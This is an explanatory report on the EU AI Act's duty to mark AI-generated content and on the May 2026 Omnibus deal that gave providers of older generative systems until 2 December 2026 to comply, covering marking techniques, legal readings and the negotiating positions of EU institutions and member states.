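# The Watermarking Compromise in the EU's May 2026 AI Omnibus Deal

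## The duty to mark AI-generated content and the ways of doing it

Article 50(2) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) requires companies that offer generative AI systems to mark the images, video, audio and text those systems produce, so that software can recognise the material as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Under a compromise that EU negotiators reached on 7 May 2026, companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were on the market before August.

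Three institutions took part in that compromise. The European Commission proposes EU laws and oversees their application. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, can amend a proposal, which becomes law only once both have adopted the same text. Their negotiators usually work out that text with the Commission in private meetings called trilogues. These end in a provisional deal, on which Parliament and Council then vote. The May deal became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, or the Omnibus. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, the regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the marking duty began.

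### What Article 50(2) demands

The duty to mark AI-generated content falls on providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and place it on the market under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. Under the consolidated wording on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must mark their systems' outputs in a format that machines can read, and must make it possible to detect that AI generated or manipulated the content. A mark is a signal in or attached to the content that lets software establish its artificial origin.

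The fullest official reading of these lines is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July 2026. The Guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission treats marking and detection as two obligations, and a provider must meet both. The provider must therefore give people who come across the content access to a detector, meaning software that checks for that provider's marking, and the detector must return a result that a person can understand. Providers may use a marking technique that the supplier of the underlying model has built in, but they remain responsible for whether it complies. Companies outside the EU have the same duty if they place their systems on the EU market.

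In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) had interpreted the paragraph as requiring both a mark that humans can understand and one for machines. Part of their criticism concerns the conflict between the two. The European Commission adopted a narrower reading in the Guidelines, under which the marking duty covers only machine-readable marks and a visible notice from the provider is optional.

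The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". The article does not define the four words. The Commission's Guidelines give them these meanings:

- Effective: the solution detects the provider's marks and so enables people to tell the system's output from other content.
- Reliable: detection is accurate in normal conditions, across the whole variety of content that the system produces.
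- Robust: detection remains accurate when conditions vary, after common alterations as well as deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: marking and detection work across different systems and companies, whichever technique each provider has chosen.

These definitions contain no numbers, so a provider cannot learn from them how many mistakes a reliable detector may make or how much compression a robust mark must survive. Schmitt and colleagues had raised the same objection to the Act itself, arguing that a company cannot tell from the legal text alone whether a particular watermark is good enough.

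Meeting the standards is also technically difficult because they conflict with one another. The European Commission procured *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026) to inform the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments on marking and labelling. The study on text, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), concluded that no single method meets every requirement. If a mark is robust enough to survive heavy editing, a forger can change a few words to make the passage defamatory, and the mark will still attribute the result to the provider. A digital signature prevents that forgery because any change invalidates it, but anyone can delete the signature. The IPTC, which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, has also stated that no current technique satisfies all four criteria, and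 it did not limit that statement to text.

Providers must meet the marking standards only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the costs and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission interprets feasibility objectively. Providers do not have to use techniques that do not yet exist or are still experimental, but a small company cannot argue that a widely used technique is infeasible because the company has too few engineers. Providers must also update their marking as the state of the art advances.

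The cost of marking carries more weight where marking would bring little benefit. The Commission's example is a car's built-in navigation system, which can use a weaker form of marking because drivers cannot export its output. Some strictly technical material that stays inside a company, such as engineering designs, needs no marking. The duty does not cover source code, single words or messages that pass only between machines.

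The duty also does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing, or where it does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. On the Commission's reading, spellchecking, red-eye removal, face blurring and the colouring of black-and-white photographs are exempt, but summaries, face swaps and the removal of a person from a picture where that changes what the picture conveys are not. Meaning matters more than the amount of change. An AI translation is exempt even though it replaces every word, while a paraphrase in the same language can fall under the duty if it changes style, structure and meaning. If one tool makes both minor edits and substantial changes, the exemption covers only the minor edits.

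The last exception is for systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. One of the Commission's examples is an AI undercover agent that investigators use online. A marked message could expose the operation. The authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances of use and include safeguards for other people's rights. It need not name the particular system. Public authorities other than the police can also rely on the exception, but the duty to mark applies again once they use the same system for ordinary work.

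### Marking by providers, labels by deployers

Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, those who use an AI system in a professional capacity, to label two kinds of content with a notice that people can see or hear. The first is deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or altered pictures, sound recordings or videos that resemble existing people, things, places or events and that someone would wrongly take to be genuine or true. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly, to include a realistic person who could plausibly exist. The second is AI-made or altered text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety.

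Providers and deployers of AI systems have different duties. Suppose a newspaper uses an image generator to make a realistic photograph of a flooded market square and publishes it next to a report on the flood. The company behind the generator is the provider, and it must put a marking in or on the image and make a detector available. The newspaper is the deployer, and it must tell readers that the image is AI-generated, for instance by labelling it "AI-generated image". It cannot rely on the provider's marking, because readers would need software to find it.

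An editor's approval does not remove the need for the label either, because the Act's exemption for human review covers only text. If a chatbot had written the accompanying report, the newspaper could publish it without a label, provided that a competent person had examined its substance and someone held editorial responsibility. The European Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum for such a review, so a spellcheck is not enough. The chatbot's provider would still have to mark the text.

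If the image showed a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, an example from the Guidelines, instead of the flood, nobody would mistake it for a real event. It would therefore not be a deepfake, and the newspaper would not have to label it. The provider would still have to mark it, because that duty covers synthetic images whether or not they could deceive anyone. Under the Act, the deployer must disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, but in a way that does not spoil the work.

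Labels and markings also get lost in different ways. A reader may crop the flood picture out of the newspaper's page and post it on a social network without the caption. Article 50 does not require the network to label the picture if it merely carries it, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve providers' markings. The marking may then be the only evidence of the picture's origin available to people who see it there, and whether it survives depends on the marking technique.

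### Kinds of marking

The Act does not prescribe a technique. Recital 133 in its explanatory preamble, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods for proving where content came from, logging and fingerprints as options that providers can use alone or in combination.

In public debate, "watermarking" often refers to all of these methods. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) examined 49 legislative and policy documents, most of them American and some from the EU, and found that terms in this field have no consistent meaning. They describe "AI watermarking" as a loose name for several mechanisms, including visible and invisible watermarks, metadata tags and detectors that work without any mark. Research papers add to the confusion. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) divides marking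 methods into visible and invisible and counts logos and content labels as visible ones, although a notice meant for people to see falls under Article 50(4), if the law requires it at all. Article 50(2) does not contain the word "watermark". The distinction between these mechanisms matters in practice because a test that defeats a metadata tag may leave a true watermark intact.

An exact copy of a file keeps any marking in the file. The marking can be lost when someone makes a new version, for example when a platform compresses an upload, a user takes a screenshot or a student retypes a paragraph.

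Signed metadata is information about origin that a provider attaches to a file and protects with a digital signature. When a generator finishes an image, its software computes a hash, a short code that depends on the exact content. It stores this hash with a statement such as "generated by AI" and signs both with the provider's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that neither the image nor the statement has changed. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

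In another of the Commission's studies, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, Fritz (2026) considered such signatures practically infeasible to forge as long as providers guard their keys. However, a dishonest signer can still sign a false statement. Cropping, compression or conversion to another format can also break the signature. Many social networks strip metadata from uploads, partly to save space, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. The method is weaker still for text. Puccetti notes that signed metadata fits only into richer file formats. It is lost when someone pastes the words into a plain message or retypes them.

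Providers can also attach unsigned metadata, such as a standard field that identifies an image as computer-generated. This costs almost nothing, and Fritz thought it useful among honest parties. But anyone with basic tools can delete the field, or add it to a genuine photograph to discredit it.

A watermark is part of the content. In an image or video, software changes the pixels slightly, normally too little for people to notice, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A detector with the right key looks for that pattern. Because the watermark is not stored in a separate part of the file, it can survive the removal of metadata, and good watermarks also survive resizing and moderate compression. Fritz found that severe cropping, heavy recompression or added noise may destroy them, and doubted that any watermark could fully withstand a second AI model that redraws the picture. A lost watermark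 is also harder to notice than a broken signature, because the image looks normal and the detector finds nothing, as it would with a real photograph. Watermarks also have no common standard, so a platform may have to run a different detector for each provider.

To watermark text, the provider's system uses a secret key to slightly bias the choice of words. Puccetti explains that detection needs only the text, the key and the rules by which the model splits text into units. The watermark therefore survives copying and pasting, and should survive accurate retyping. Rewording can remove it, and a short message may contain too few words for a detector to find it.

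Logs and fingerprints let a provider identify AI-generated content without adding anything to the file. The provider stores a record of what its system produced, or a fingerprint, which is a compact code computed from each output, and later compares a doubtful item with its records. This works even if someone strips the metadata, and a text retyped word for word still matches a stored copy. A strict fingerprint fails after one altered pixel or letter, while a tolerant one survives compression but produces more false matches. Outsiders also depend on the provider to keep the records and answer queries. Privacy law restricts what those records may contain, and the European Commission advises against processing information about a content's creator for marking and detection.

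The word "fingerprint" has a second meaning in this field. Fritz uses it for the statistical traces that generators unintentionally leave in their output. Forensic software tries to detect AI-generated content by recognising these traces, without relying on marks. This can help where someone has removed every mark, but the software becomes less accurate when new generators appear and sometimes flags genuine material as artificial.

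The methods fail under different conditions, so providers can combine them, and anyone who wants to hide an image's origin must then defeat each one. Puccetti recommends using metadata and watermarking together for general-purpose text generators, but notes that a forger can still delete the signed metadata, change a few words and pass on a text whose watermark identifies the provider as its source.

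## What the deal changed and which systems it covers

The May 2026 deal gave some providers more time to start marking AI-generated content but did not change what marking requires. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the extension to the AI Act as Article 111(4). It covers systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, including general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Providers of such systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement in Article 50(2).

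Recital 38 of the Omnibus justifies the extra time on the grounds that providers should have a reasonable period to adapt their practices without disrupting the market. It describes a four-month transitional period, only for providers whose systems were already on the market.

### A transition period for older systems

The marking duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026, and only providers of older systems could wait until December. Many summaries of the deal state that the EU postponed the duty to December, which is wrong for new systems.

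The difference comes from where the negotiators put the new rule. Article 113 of the AI Act lists the dates on which its parts begin to apply, and a general postponement would have needed a new date there. The Omnibus contains such dates for other subjects. It moves the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of products, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material and "nudifier" systems, which make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For Article 50, the negotiators kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and wrote the extra time into Article 111, which covers systems already on the market when new rules arrive.

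Without that addition, older systems would also have had to comply on 2 August. The European Commission says in its Guidelines that Article 50 applies to every system in its scope, regardless of when it reached the market. The Act already had a rule sparing older high-risk systems, but the Commission reads that rule as covering only the high-risk requirements, not marking.

The Commission calls Article 111(4) a "targeted grandfathering rule". Grandfathering often permanently leaves existing products under the old rules, as the Act does for many high-risk systems whose design doesn't change. The transition period for marking was much more limited because it ended for every older system on the same day. It covered both halves of Article 50(2), so providers of older systems could also wait until December to offer a detector.

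Article 111(4) mentions systems placed on the market, meaning those a provider has made available to others in the EU for the first time. It does not mention systems that are only put into service, such as a chatbot a public authority builds for its own use, although Article 111(2), which the same regulation rewrote, mentions both. Under a literal reading, the authority would have had no extra time. The European Commission's Guidelines describe the transition period as covering both groups. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission's reading fits the rule's purpose better, since an authority with a chatbot already in use needs time to adapt it just as a seller does.

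### Why early accounts of the deal were wrong

When negotiators announced the deal on 7 May, companies could not tell which systems would get the extra time. Parliament said in its press release, republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *AI Act*, that the law "delays the application of watermarking obligations" until 2 December 2026, but it did not mention older systems. The Council of the EU referred in its press release, *AI*, to a shorter "grace period" for providers. That phrase suggests a duty that has already begun, but the Council did not explain who would benefit either.

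Law firms had to advise their clients on this basis. On the day of the announcement, Simmons & Simmons noted in *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* (2026) that the full text was not yet available. Among other uncertainties, the firm did not know whether the watermarking delay would apply only to systems on the market before 2 August or to all systems.

Other firms did not mention the doubt. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which relied on the two press releases, gave 2 December as the new deadline for the watermarking requirements and described a four-month postponement. White & Case, in *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*, also cited the press releases and welcomed the clarity the agreement gave businesses. In an 18 May article for the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Provisional Agreement on the AI Omnibus*, Böcker and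 Strehlau (2026) also treated 2 December as the date for the duty in general.

Böcker and Strehlau wrote that the negotiators had brought the date forward, while Taylor Wessing wrote that they had postponed it. Both descriptions have a basis, because the agreed date of 2 December is later than the date in the law at the time, 2 August, but earlier than the date in the Commission's proposal, 2 February 2027.

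The mistake persisted after the text became public. On 20 July, Akin's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026) summarised the Article 50 duties as starting on 2 August except for generative AI systems, which had until 2 December. This wrongly implied that a generator launched in October would have two months to comply, and that a chatbot's provider could put off every Article 50 duty until December. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) had correctly stated on 9 July that the December date applied to systems on the market before 2 August and the August date to all later ones. A company that relied on the shorter summaries to plan an autumn launch risked releasing a product that broke the law from its first day.

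Accounts also differ on the length of the extra time. The Council of the EU announced a reduction from six months to three, and Böcker and Strehlau repeated those figures. The figure in Recital 38 is four months, which matches the calendar, since three months from 2 August would have ended on 2 November. The Council's six-month figure is correct for the Commission's proposed date of 2 February 2027. The Council repeated the three-month figure, again without explanation, in its press release on the law's final adoption, which the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, posted under the title *Artificial Intelligence*. The discrepancy has no legal effect, because Article 111(4) sets a date rather than a number of months.

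### From provisional deal to law

The talks ended in the early hours of 7 May, although the Council's papers date the agreement to 6 May. The deal was still only political and did not change the AI Act. On 13 May the Permanent Representatives Committee, where the member states' ambassadors to the EU prepare the Council's decisions, confirmed the compromise text (Council of the EU, *Letter sent to the European Parliament*, 2026). In the letter, the Council committed to approving the text if Parliament adopted it. Agence Europe reported the same day that Parliament planned a committee vote on 2 June and a plenary vote later that month (*EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package*, 2026).

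Parliament kept to this timetable. Its committees for the internal market and for civil liberties approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). Two groups on the right, Patriots for Europe and the European Conservatives and Reformists, then tabled 14 amendments between them. Under Parliament's rules, members could vote on these only if they first passed a motion from Patriots for Europe to take up amendments in place of the deal. On 16 June the plenary adopted the compromise text and no other amendment, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Members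 were voting on the whole Omnibus, so these figures are weak evidence of their views on marking.

The Council approved the act on 29 June. The act is dated 8 July and carries the names of the presidents of both institutions. It was published in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

EU laws normally enter into force on the twentieth day after publication unless they specify another date. For the Omnibus that would have been 13 August. The marking duty began on 2 August, so providers of older systems would have had to comply for eleven days before receiving extra time. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU avoided this by choosing the third day after publication, and they cited the approaching start of the AI Act's general application as the reason for urgency.

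The schedule still left providers little certainty. Until 27 July, the law in force required every generative system to comply on 2 August, and anyone who slowed work on marking after the May announcement was relying on a deal that Parliament or the Council could reject. Böcker and Strehlau had warned companies in May not to base their plans solely on the expected delay of the high-risk rules. The same advice applied to marking, because the two changes depended on the same votes.

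### How the rule applies to three systems

Suppose a company has sold an image generator in the EU since March 2026. Because the generator was on the market before 2 August, the company had until 2 December to start marking the generator's images and provide a detector. An image generated on 1 December could lawfully be unmarked, but one generated on 3 December must be marked.

Unmarked images from the transition period will remain in circulation. The European Commission states that providers need not retroactively mark content generated before 2 August. It does not discuss content that older systems produced between August and December, but the same seems to apply, since Article 111(4) did not require those systems to mark their output at the time. A detector will therefore find no mark in many AI-generated images from the autumn of 2026, even if nobody has tampered with them.

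The transition period did not help the company's professional customers. A newspaper that used the March generator in September to make a realistic picture of a flood still had to label it, because the deployer's duty under Article 50(4) began on 2 August. If the picture later lost its label, it might have had no marking to show where it came from.

A company that first offered an image generator in the EU on 20 August 2026 would have had no extra time. The European Commission expects providers to meet their transparency duties by the time they place a system on the market, so marking and a detector would have had to be ready that day. Earlier sales in the United States would not have changed this, since the Act concerns the EU market. Selling an older generator as well would not have helped either, because Article 111(4) depends on when each system reached the market.

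So in September, two similar generators could compete for the same customers while only the newer one had to mark its images. Recital 38 offers a partial justification, which is that a company still preparing a launch can build marking into the product, whereas the provider of an existing service has to change it while people are using it. But the fixed date favoured companies that launched just before it. A generator released on 1 August had four months longer to comply than one released a day later, even though both developers had known about the duty for the same length of time.

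The law is less clear about a chatbot on the market since 2025 whose provider replaced its underlying model in September 2026. The model is the trained network that produces the text, and the system is the product people use. The marking duty applies to the system. If the chatbot remained the same system after the change, its provider had until 2 December to start marking its text. If the new model turned it into a new system, the provider had to mark its text from the new version's release.

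Article 111(4) contains no rule on updates, unlike Article 111(2), which covers high-risk systems. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to older high-risk systems only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the high-risk rules begin to apply. Under recital 39, any such change obliges the provider to comply in full. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU rewrote Article 111(2) and created Article 111(4) in the same point of the Omnibus, but did not repeat the clause on changes for marking. This supports the view that the chatbot kept its extra time.

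The purposes of the two paragraphs support the same conclusion. An older high-risk system can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case it must comply by 2 August 2030. Without a clause on significant changes, a provider could redesign such a system repeatedly and never have to comply. The transition period for marking lasted only four months, so the legislators had less reason to guard against this.

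The argument on the other side is that a provider could have replaced almost everything in an old chatbot, kept the name, and released what was in substance a new product without marking. The European Commission accepts elsewhere in the Guidelines that modification can produce a new system. In its example, a company modifies another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, puts it into service under its own name, and so becomes the provider of a new system. The company and the name also change in that example, so it does not settle what happens when a provider updates its own chatbot. The Commission's passage on the transition period does not mention updates.

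The wording of Article 111(4) therefore favours the provider, at least if the chatbot kept its name and purpose and users experienced the new model as an upgrade. The provider's case would be weaker if it had marketed the new version as a separate product. The chatbot has had to comply under either reading since 2 December, so the question now matters only for unmarked text it produced between the update and that date.

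The Commission is explicit that the transition period covers a chatbot's generation of content but not its interaction with people. The provider of the 2025 chatbot therefore had to make sure from 2 August that users knew they were dealing with AI, even while its text could remain unmarked.

### The duties that began on 2 August

The Omnibus deferred only one of the duties in Article 50, and only for older systems, as Gleiss Lutz notes in *Update on AI transparency in advertising*. The table shows when each duty began to apply to systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. Later systems had no transition period under any of the four paragraphs.

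| Paragraph | Duty | Who must comply | Date for older systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Inform people that they are interacting with AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Mark AI-generated content and make it detectable | Provider | 2 December 2026 |
| 50(3) | Inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(4) | Label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

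The duty in Article 50(1) has a narrow exception for cases where it is obvious that people are dealing with AI. As William Fry explains in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), the Commission does not accept that people will recognise a chatbot in a particular conversation merely because the public knows that chatbots exist. A notice in the terms and conditions does not satisfy the duty, and neither does a machine-readable mark that users cannot perceive. AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf, must also disclose whom they are acting for. Providers that used the transition period for marking still had to meet these requirements by 2 August.

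Article 50(3) covers software that infers people's emotions, or sorts people into categories, from biometric data such as their faces or voices. The deployer must tell people about the system no later than when they are first exposed to it. William Fry notes that this applies whether the software analyses people live or from recordings.

The later dates for high-risk systems do not affect these duties either. A recruitment chatbot, for example, may be a high-risk system whose provider does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027. The European Commission treats the two sets of obligations as cumulative, so from 2 August 2026 the provider must still ensure that applicants know they are talking to a machine.

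The Commission does not require deployers to label deepfakes they made before 2 August 2026, or public-interest texts they both made and published before that date. If a chatbot wrote an article on a local election in July and a newspaper published it on 3 August, the article needed a label unless it qualified for the exemption for human review and editorial responsibility. The Commission encourages those who still distribute older, unlabelled deepfakes to label them, but it does not expect them to search whole archives or alter packaging already printed.

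## The dispute over how much time to give

The three institutions disagreed about how long providers of older systems could go without meeting the marking duty, though none proposed dropping it. Proposals ranged from no extra time to a full year.

| Deadline for older systems | Extra time | Who proposed or supported it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | None | Austria, Belgium, Greece, Spain and, as its first choice, Poland |
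| 2 November 2026 | Three months | European Parliament; Poland as a fallback |
| 2 December 2026 | Four months | The final deal |
| 2 February 2027 | Six months | European Commission; Council of the EU |
| 2 August 2027 | Twelve months | A leaked Commission draft; CCIA Europe, a technology trade association |

### The Commission's case for six months

The first proposed grace period to become public was one year. *LEAKED* (2025), published by the law firm CMS on 10 November 2025, described a working draft of the Omnibus that would have given providers of generators already on the market that long to retrofit machine-readable watermarks, with penalties starting on 2 August 2027. Nine days later, the Commission formally proposed six months, until 2 February 2027.

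The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, explains the reasons for the transition period. Many respondents to a call for evidence that autumn, especially businesses, said they feared retroactive requirements because adding marking to existing systems would be costly and technically difficult. In response, the Commission proposed a transition period, which it expected would let companies adapt gradually and avoid expensive changes to those systems.

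A company whose image generator is already on the market must add a watermark to a system that customers are using, and they will notice any faults. It must also check that the watermark does not reduce image quality, make sure that its own export functions keep any metadata, and build a detector that the public can use.

This explains why older systems might deserve more time than new ones, but not why they needed six months. The Commission did not estimate how long a retrofit takes or what it costs, although it estimated the savings from several other parts of the Omnibus. It expected total savings of about €297 million to €433 million a year, most of it from softening the duty to train staff in AI (€222.75 million) and from postponing the high-risk rules (€68 million to €204 million). None of the total came from marking. The Commission said it had no reliable evidence for calculating savings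 from the measures it left out.

A formal impact assessment might have filled the gap, but the Commission did not carry one out. It argued that its amendments were technical, which not everyone accepted. In a March 2026 briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Maria Niestadt of the European Parliament's research service notes that under the EU's own guidance on lawmaking, the Commission should assess impacts whenever it has a choice between policy options. The marking date looks like such a choice, since the Commission had considered twelve months and settled on six.

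Officials accepted that later dates could delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but they judged the delay proportionate because applying the rules on time might prove unworkable or extremely costly. They were assessing the Act's timeline in general and did not discuss the effects unmarked images or recordings might have in the meantime.

### Industry's argument about missing guidance

Businesses also argued that they could not build to unfinished standards. Providers were waiting for the Code of Practice and the Commission's Guidelines to explain four standards that the Act left undefined, and neither document was final when the Council and Parliament settled their positions in March 2026. A company that moved early risked building a system it would later have to replace.

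The Commission's consultations support the general complaint. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to meet parts of the Act ahead of time, and received 44 responses. 75% named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance as obstacles. The survey is weak evidence on marking, however, because it was small, almost half the respondents had more than 750 employees, and the question covered the whole Act.

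In its position paper *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (February 2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE likewise justified a pause by pointing to missing standards and guidance. It wanted to remove time pressure from the debate so that legislators could examine whether the AI Act works in practice. Its argument concerned the Act as a whole. On marking in particular, CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, made the most far-reaching request that Niestadt records. It asked for six months on top of the Commission's six, which would have moved the date to August 2027, the same as in the leaked draft.

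Germany made a narrower version of the argument. Its government was still examining the general transition period when it sent written comments to the Council in February. It called Article 50 important for democracy and a quick start crucial, but saw a problem for AI systems sold between businesses, because work on the Code was running late and companies needed time to implement the requirement. It suggested a separate deadline of 2 August 2027 for generators intended exclusively for industrial use. A plausible example is a machine builder's tool for producing synthetic training images. Few people outside the factory would see the output, so a delay would do little harm to public debate.

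Denmark asked that guidance be available at least six months before the rules it explains begin to apply. The Danish government was thinking mainly of the high-risk requirements and did not apply the idea to marking. If it had done so, the marking rules would have begun to apply close to the date the Commission proposed, since the Guidelines eventually appeared on 20 July 2026 and six months from then is 20 January 2027.

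The two arguments for more time support different rules, though. The lack of guidance left a company launching its first generator in September 2026 with as many unanswered questions as one that had sold a generator for years, so this argument supports a later date for all systems. Germany's proposal went partly in that direction, because it covered new as well as existing industrial generators. The difficulty of retrofitting justifies extra time only for older systems, and all three institutions limited the extra time to those. Late guidance may have made the transition period more attractive to legislators, but it cannot explain why they gave new systems no extra time.

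### Five governments against any delay

Member governments in the Council made the most detailed case for keeping the August date. Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a second compromise text on 18 February 2026 that kept the Commission's date of 2 February 2027. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains replies from twenty-one governments, six of which commented on the marking paragraph. Germany asked for its industrial exception, and the other five opposed the delay.

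Poland called the matter its first priority and a red line. It argued that machine-readable marks let software identify AI-generated content, which helps platforms moderate content, fact-checkers and newsrooms verify material faster and decide what to investigate first, and regulators audit whether companies comply. Poland described marking as one of the few safeguards that work before manipulative content spreads. If the EU postponed it, Poland said, AI-generated content would remain "largely indistinguishable from authentic content at scale", which it considered especially dangerous given the geopolitical situation and upcoming elections.

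The design of the transition period strengthens the Polish argument. The extra time applied to every generator already in use, while new products started with no users, so most AI-generated content in the first months would probably come from systems that did not yet have to mark it.

Austria's government disputed the need for extra time. It wrote that providers had already had enough, and that market supervisors could push companies to comply through corrective measures that need not include fines. This is a serious alternative to a delay. The duty would have begun on time for everyone, and a provider making an honest effort could have expected an instruction to improve rather than a penalty. But that provider would still have been breaking the law and would have had to rely on the authorities' patience, which companies asking for legal certainty wanted to avoid.

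Belgium accepted that marking was technically difficult to introduce without guidelines, but it still opposed the six-month postponement, which it said would raise major questions about the protection of individuals and transparency around deepfakes. Greece wanted the paragraph deleted. It argued that, given the AI systems then on the European market, transparency duties were among those that mattered most to citizens. Spain sided with Poland, though it did not make the issue a red line. It warned that forgeries could deceive millions of people and that minors and people at risk of social exclusion were particularly vulnerable.

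These objections rest partly on a confusion between marking and labelling. Belgium called the postponed duty a "labelling obligation", but no version of the text postponed the deployers' duty to label deepfakes. The transition period postponed only the marking, which can still identify AI-generated content when a label is missing. That delay is a loss, but a smaller one than the Belgian and Spanish comments suggest. None of the five governments estimated how much deception the marks would prevent, so they offered no more figures than the Commission did.

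Poland also offered a compromise. Providers would have three months, until 2 November 2026, to comply, but penalties and enforcement would not begin until 2 February 2027, so providers could correct mistakes in the meantime without being punished. Poland thought this would give companies time to apply the Commission's guidance while limiting the harm to society.

The Council did not take up the offer. It kept the full six months in the negotiating mandate it adopted on 13 March, as Niestadt reports. The five governments could not have blocked this on their own, because their countries together have about a quarter of the EU's population, and blocking a Council decision takes at least four states with more than 35% of it.

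### Parliament's three months

Five days later, the European Parliament's committees for the internal market and for civil liberties chose 2 November 2026, the date that Poland had offered as a fallback. According to the Parliament's press release *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, members favoured giving providers more time, but less than the Commission wanted. The committees adopted their joint position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The plenary followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. Both votes, like the one in June, concerned the whole Omnibus.

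Parliament's reasons for three months are harder to find than the date itself. The rapporteurs, the two members who steered the file, were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. Neither mentioned marking in the press release. Kokalari called for predictable rules, less overlap with other laws and clarity for companies about whether their systems are high-risk, while McNamara welcomed the proposed ban on "nudification" apps.

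The rapporteurs also wrote an explanatory statement for the committees' report. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the advertising industry, quotes them as saying that a postponement was necessary because standards, guidelines and the bodies that check compliance were all late. They were writing about the high-risk rules, however. (The same article gives the Commission's transition period for marking as three months, when it was six.)

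The committees were willing to postpone the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software by sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027, but allowed three months for marking. This suggests that Parliament accepted that providers needed some extra time but considered marking either more urgent or easier, though it did not say which.

Consumer and civil-society groups pressed Parliament from the same side, though most of their recorded objections concern other parts of the Omnibus. In Niestadt's survey of reactions, the European consumer organisation BEUC worries about delayed implementation in general. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl object to the later dates for high-risk systems. Before the proposal appeared, a coalition of civil-society organisations and trade unions had demanded that the Commission stop any attempt to reopen the AI Act.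 In February 2026 campaigners wrote again, this time to keep the public register of systems that providers have classified as not high-risk.

The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They supported the general aim of solving practical problems with the Act. According to Niestadt's summary, they objected to deleting the registration requirement and weakening the duty to train staff, and called for strict limits on using sensitive personal data to correct bias. The summary includes no view from them on the marking date.

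In the European Commission's consultation, consumer associations and other non-governmental organisations, along with some standards bodies and citizens, warned that a slower timetable would discourage companies from investing in compliance. This argument applies directly to marking. If one provider spent money in 2025 to be ready for August 2026 while a provider of a similar generator waited, an extension rewards the one that waited. It also gives both providers reason to think the next deadline may move, which makes early investment look unwise. A longer extension strengthens this effect, and a short one with a fixed end date limits it.

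### From the April talks to 2 December

When negotiations began in April, Parliament and the Council were only three months apart on marking. Both wanted a transition period that applied only to older systems and ended on a fixed date. The governments that opposed any delay had failed to persuade the Council, and neither mandate included the extra six months that CCIA Europe wanted.

The talks failed at the end of April over a different matter. Matheson's *Provisional agreement reached on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* (2026) traces the breakdown to AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, medical devices and industrial machinery. Parliament wanted to take such products largely out of the AI Act so that manufacturers would not face two sets of rules. The Council resisted, sharing civil-society groups' concern that the product laws do not deal adequately with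 AI risks. In the 7 May deal, negotiators made this change only for machinery.

By then both sides were short of time. Unless they changed the law before 2 August, the original high-risk rules would apply from that day, probably before the supporting standards were ready, as Covington's blog Inside Privacy (2026) had pointed out in March. There would also be no transition period for marking. Poland and its four allies would then get the date they wanted, but they would lose the high-risk postponement, which both the Council and Parliament supported.

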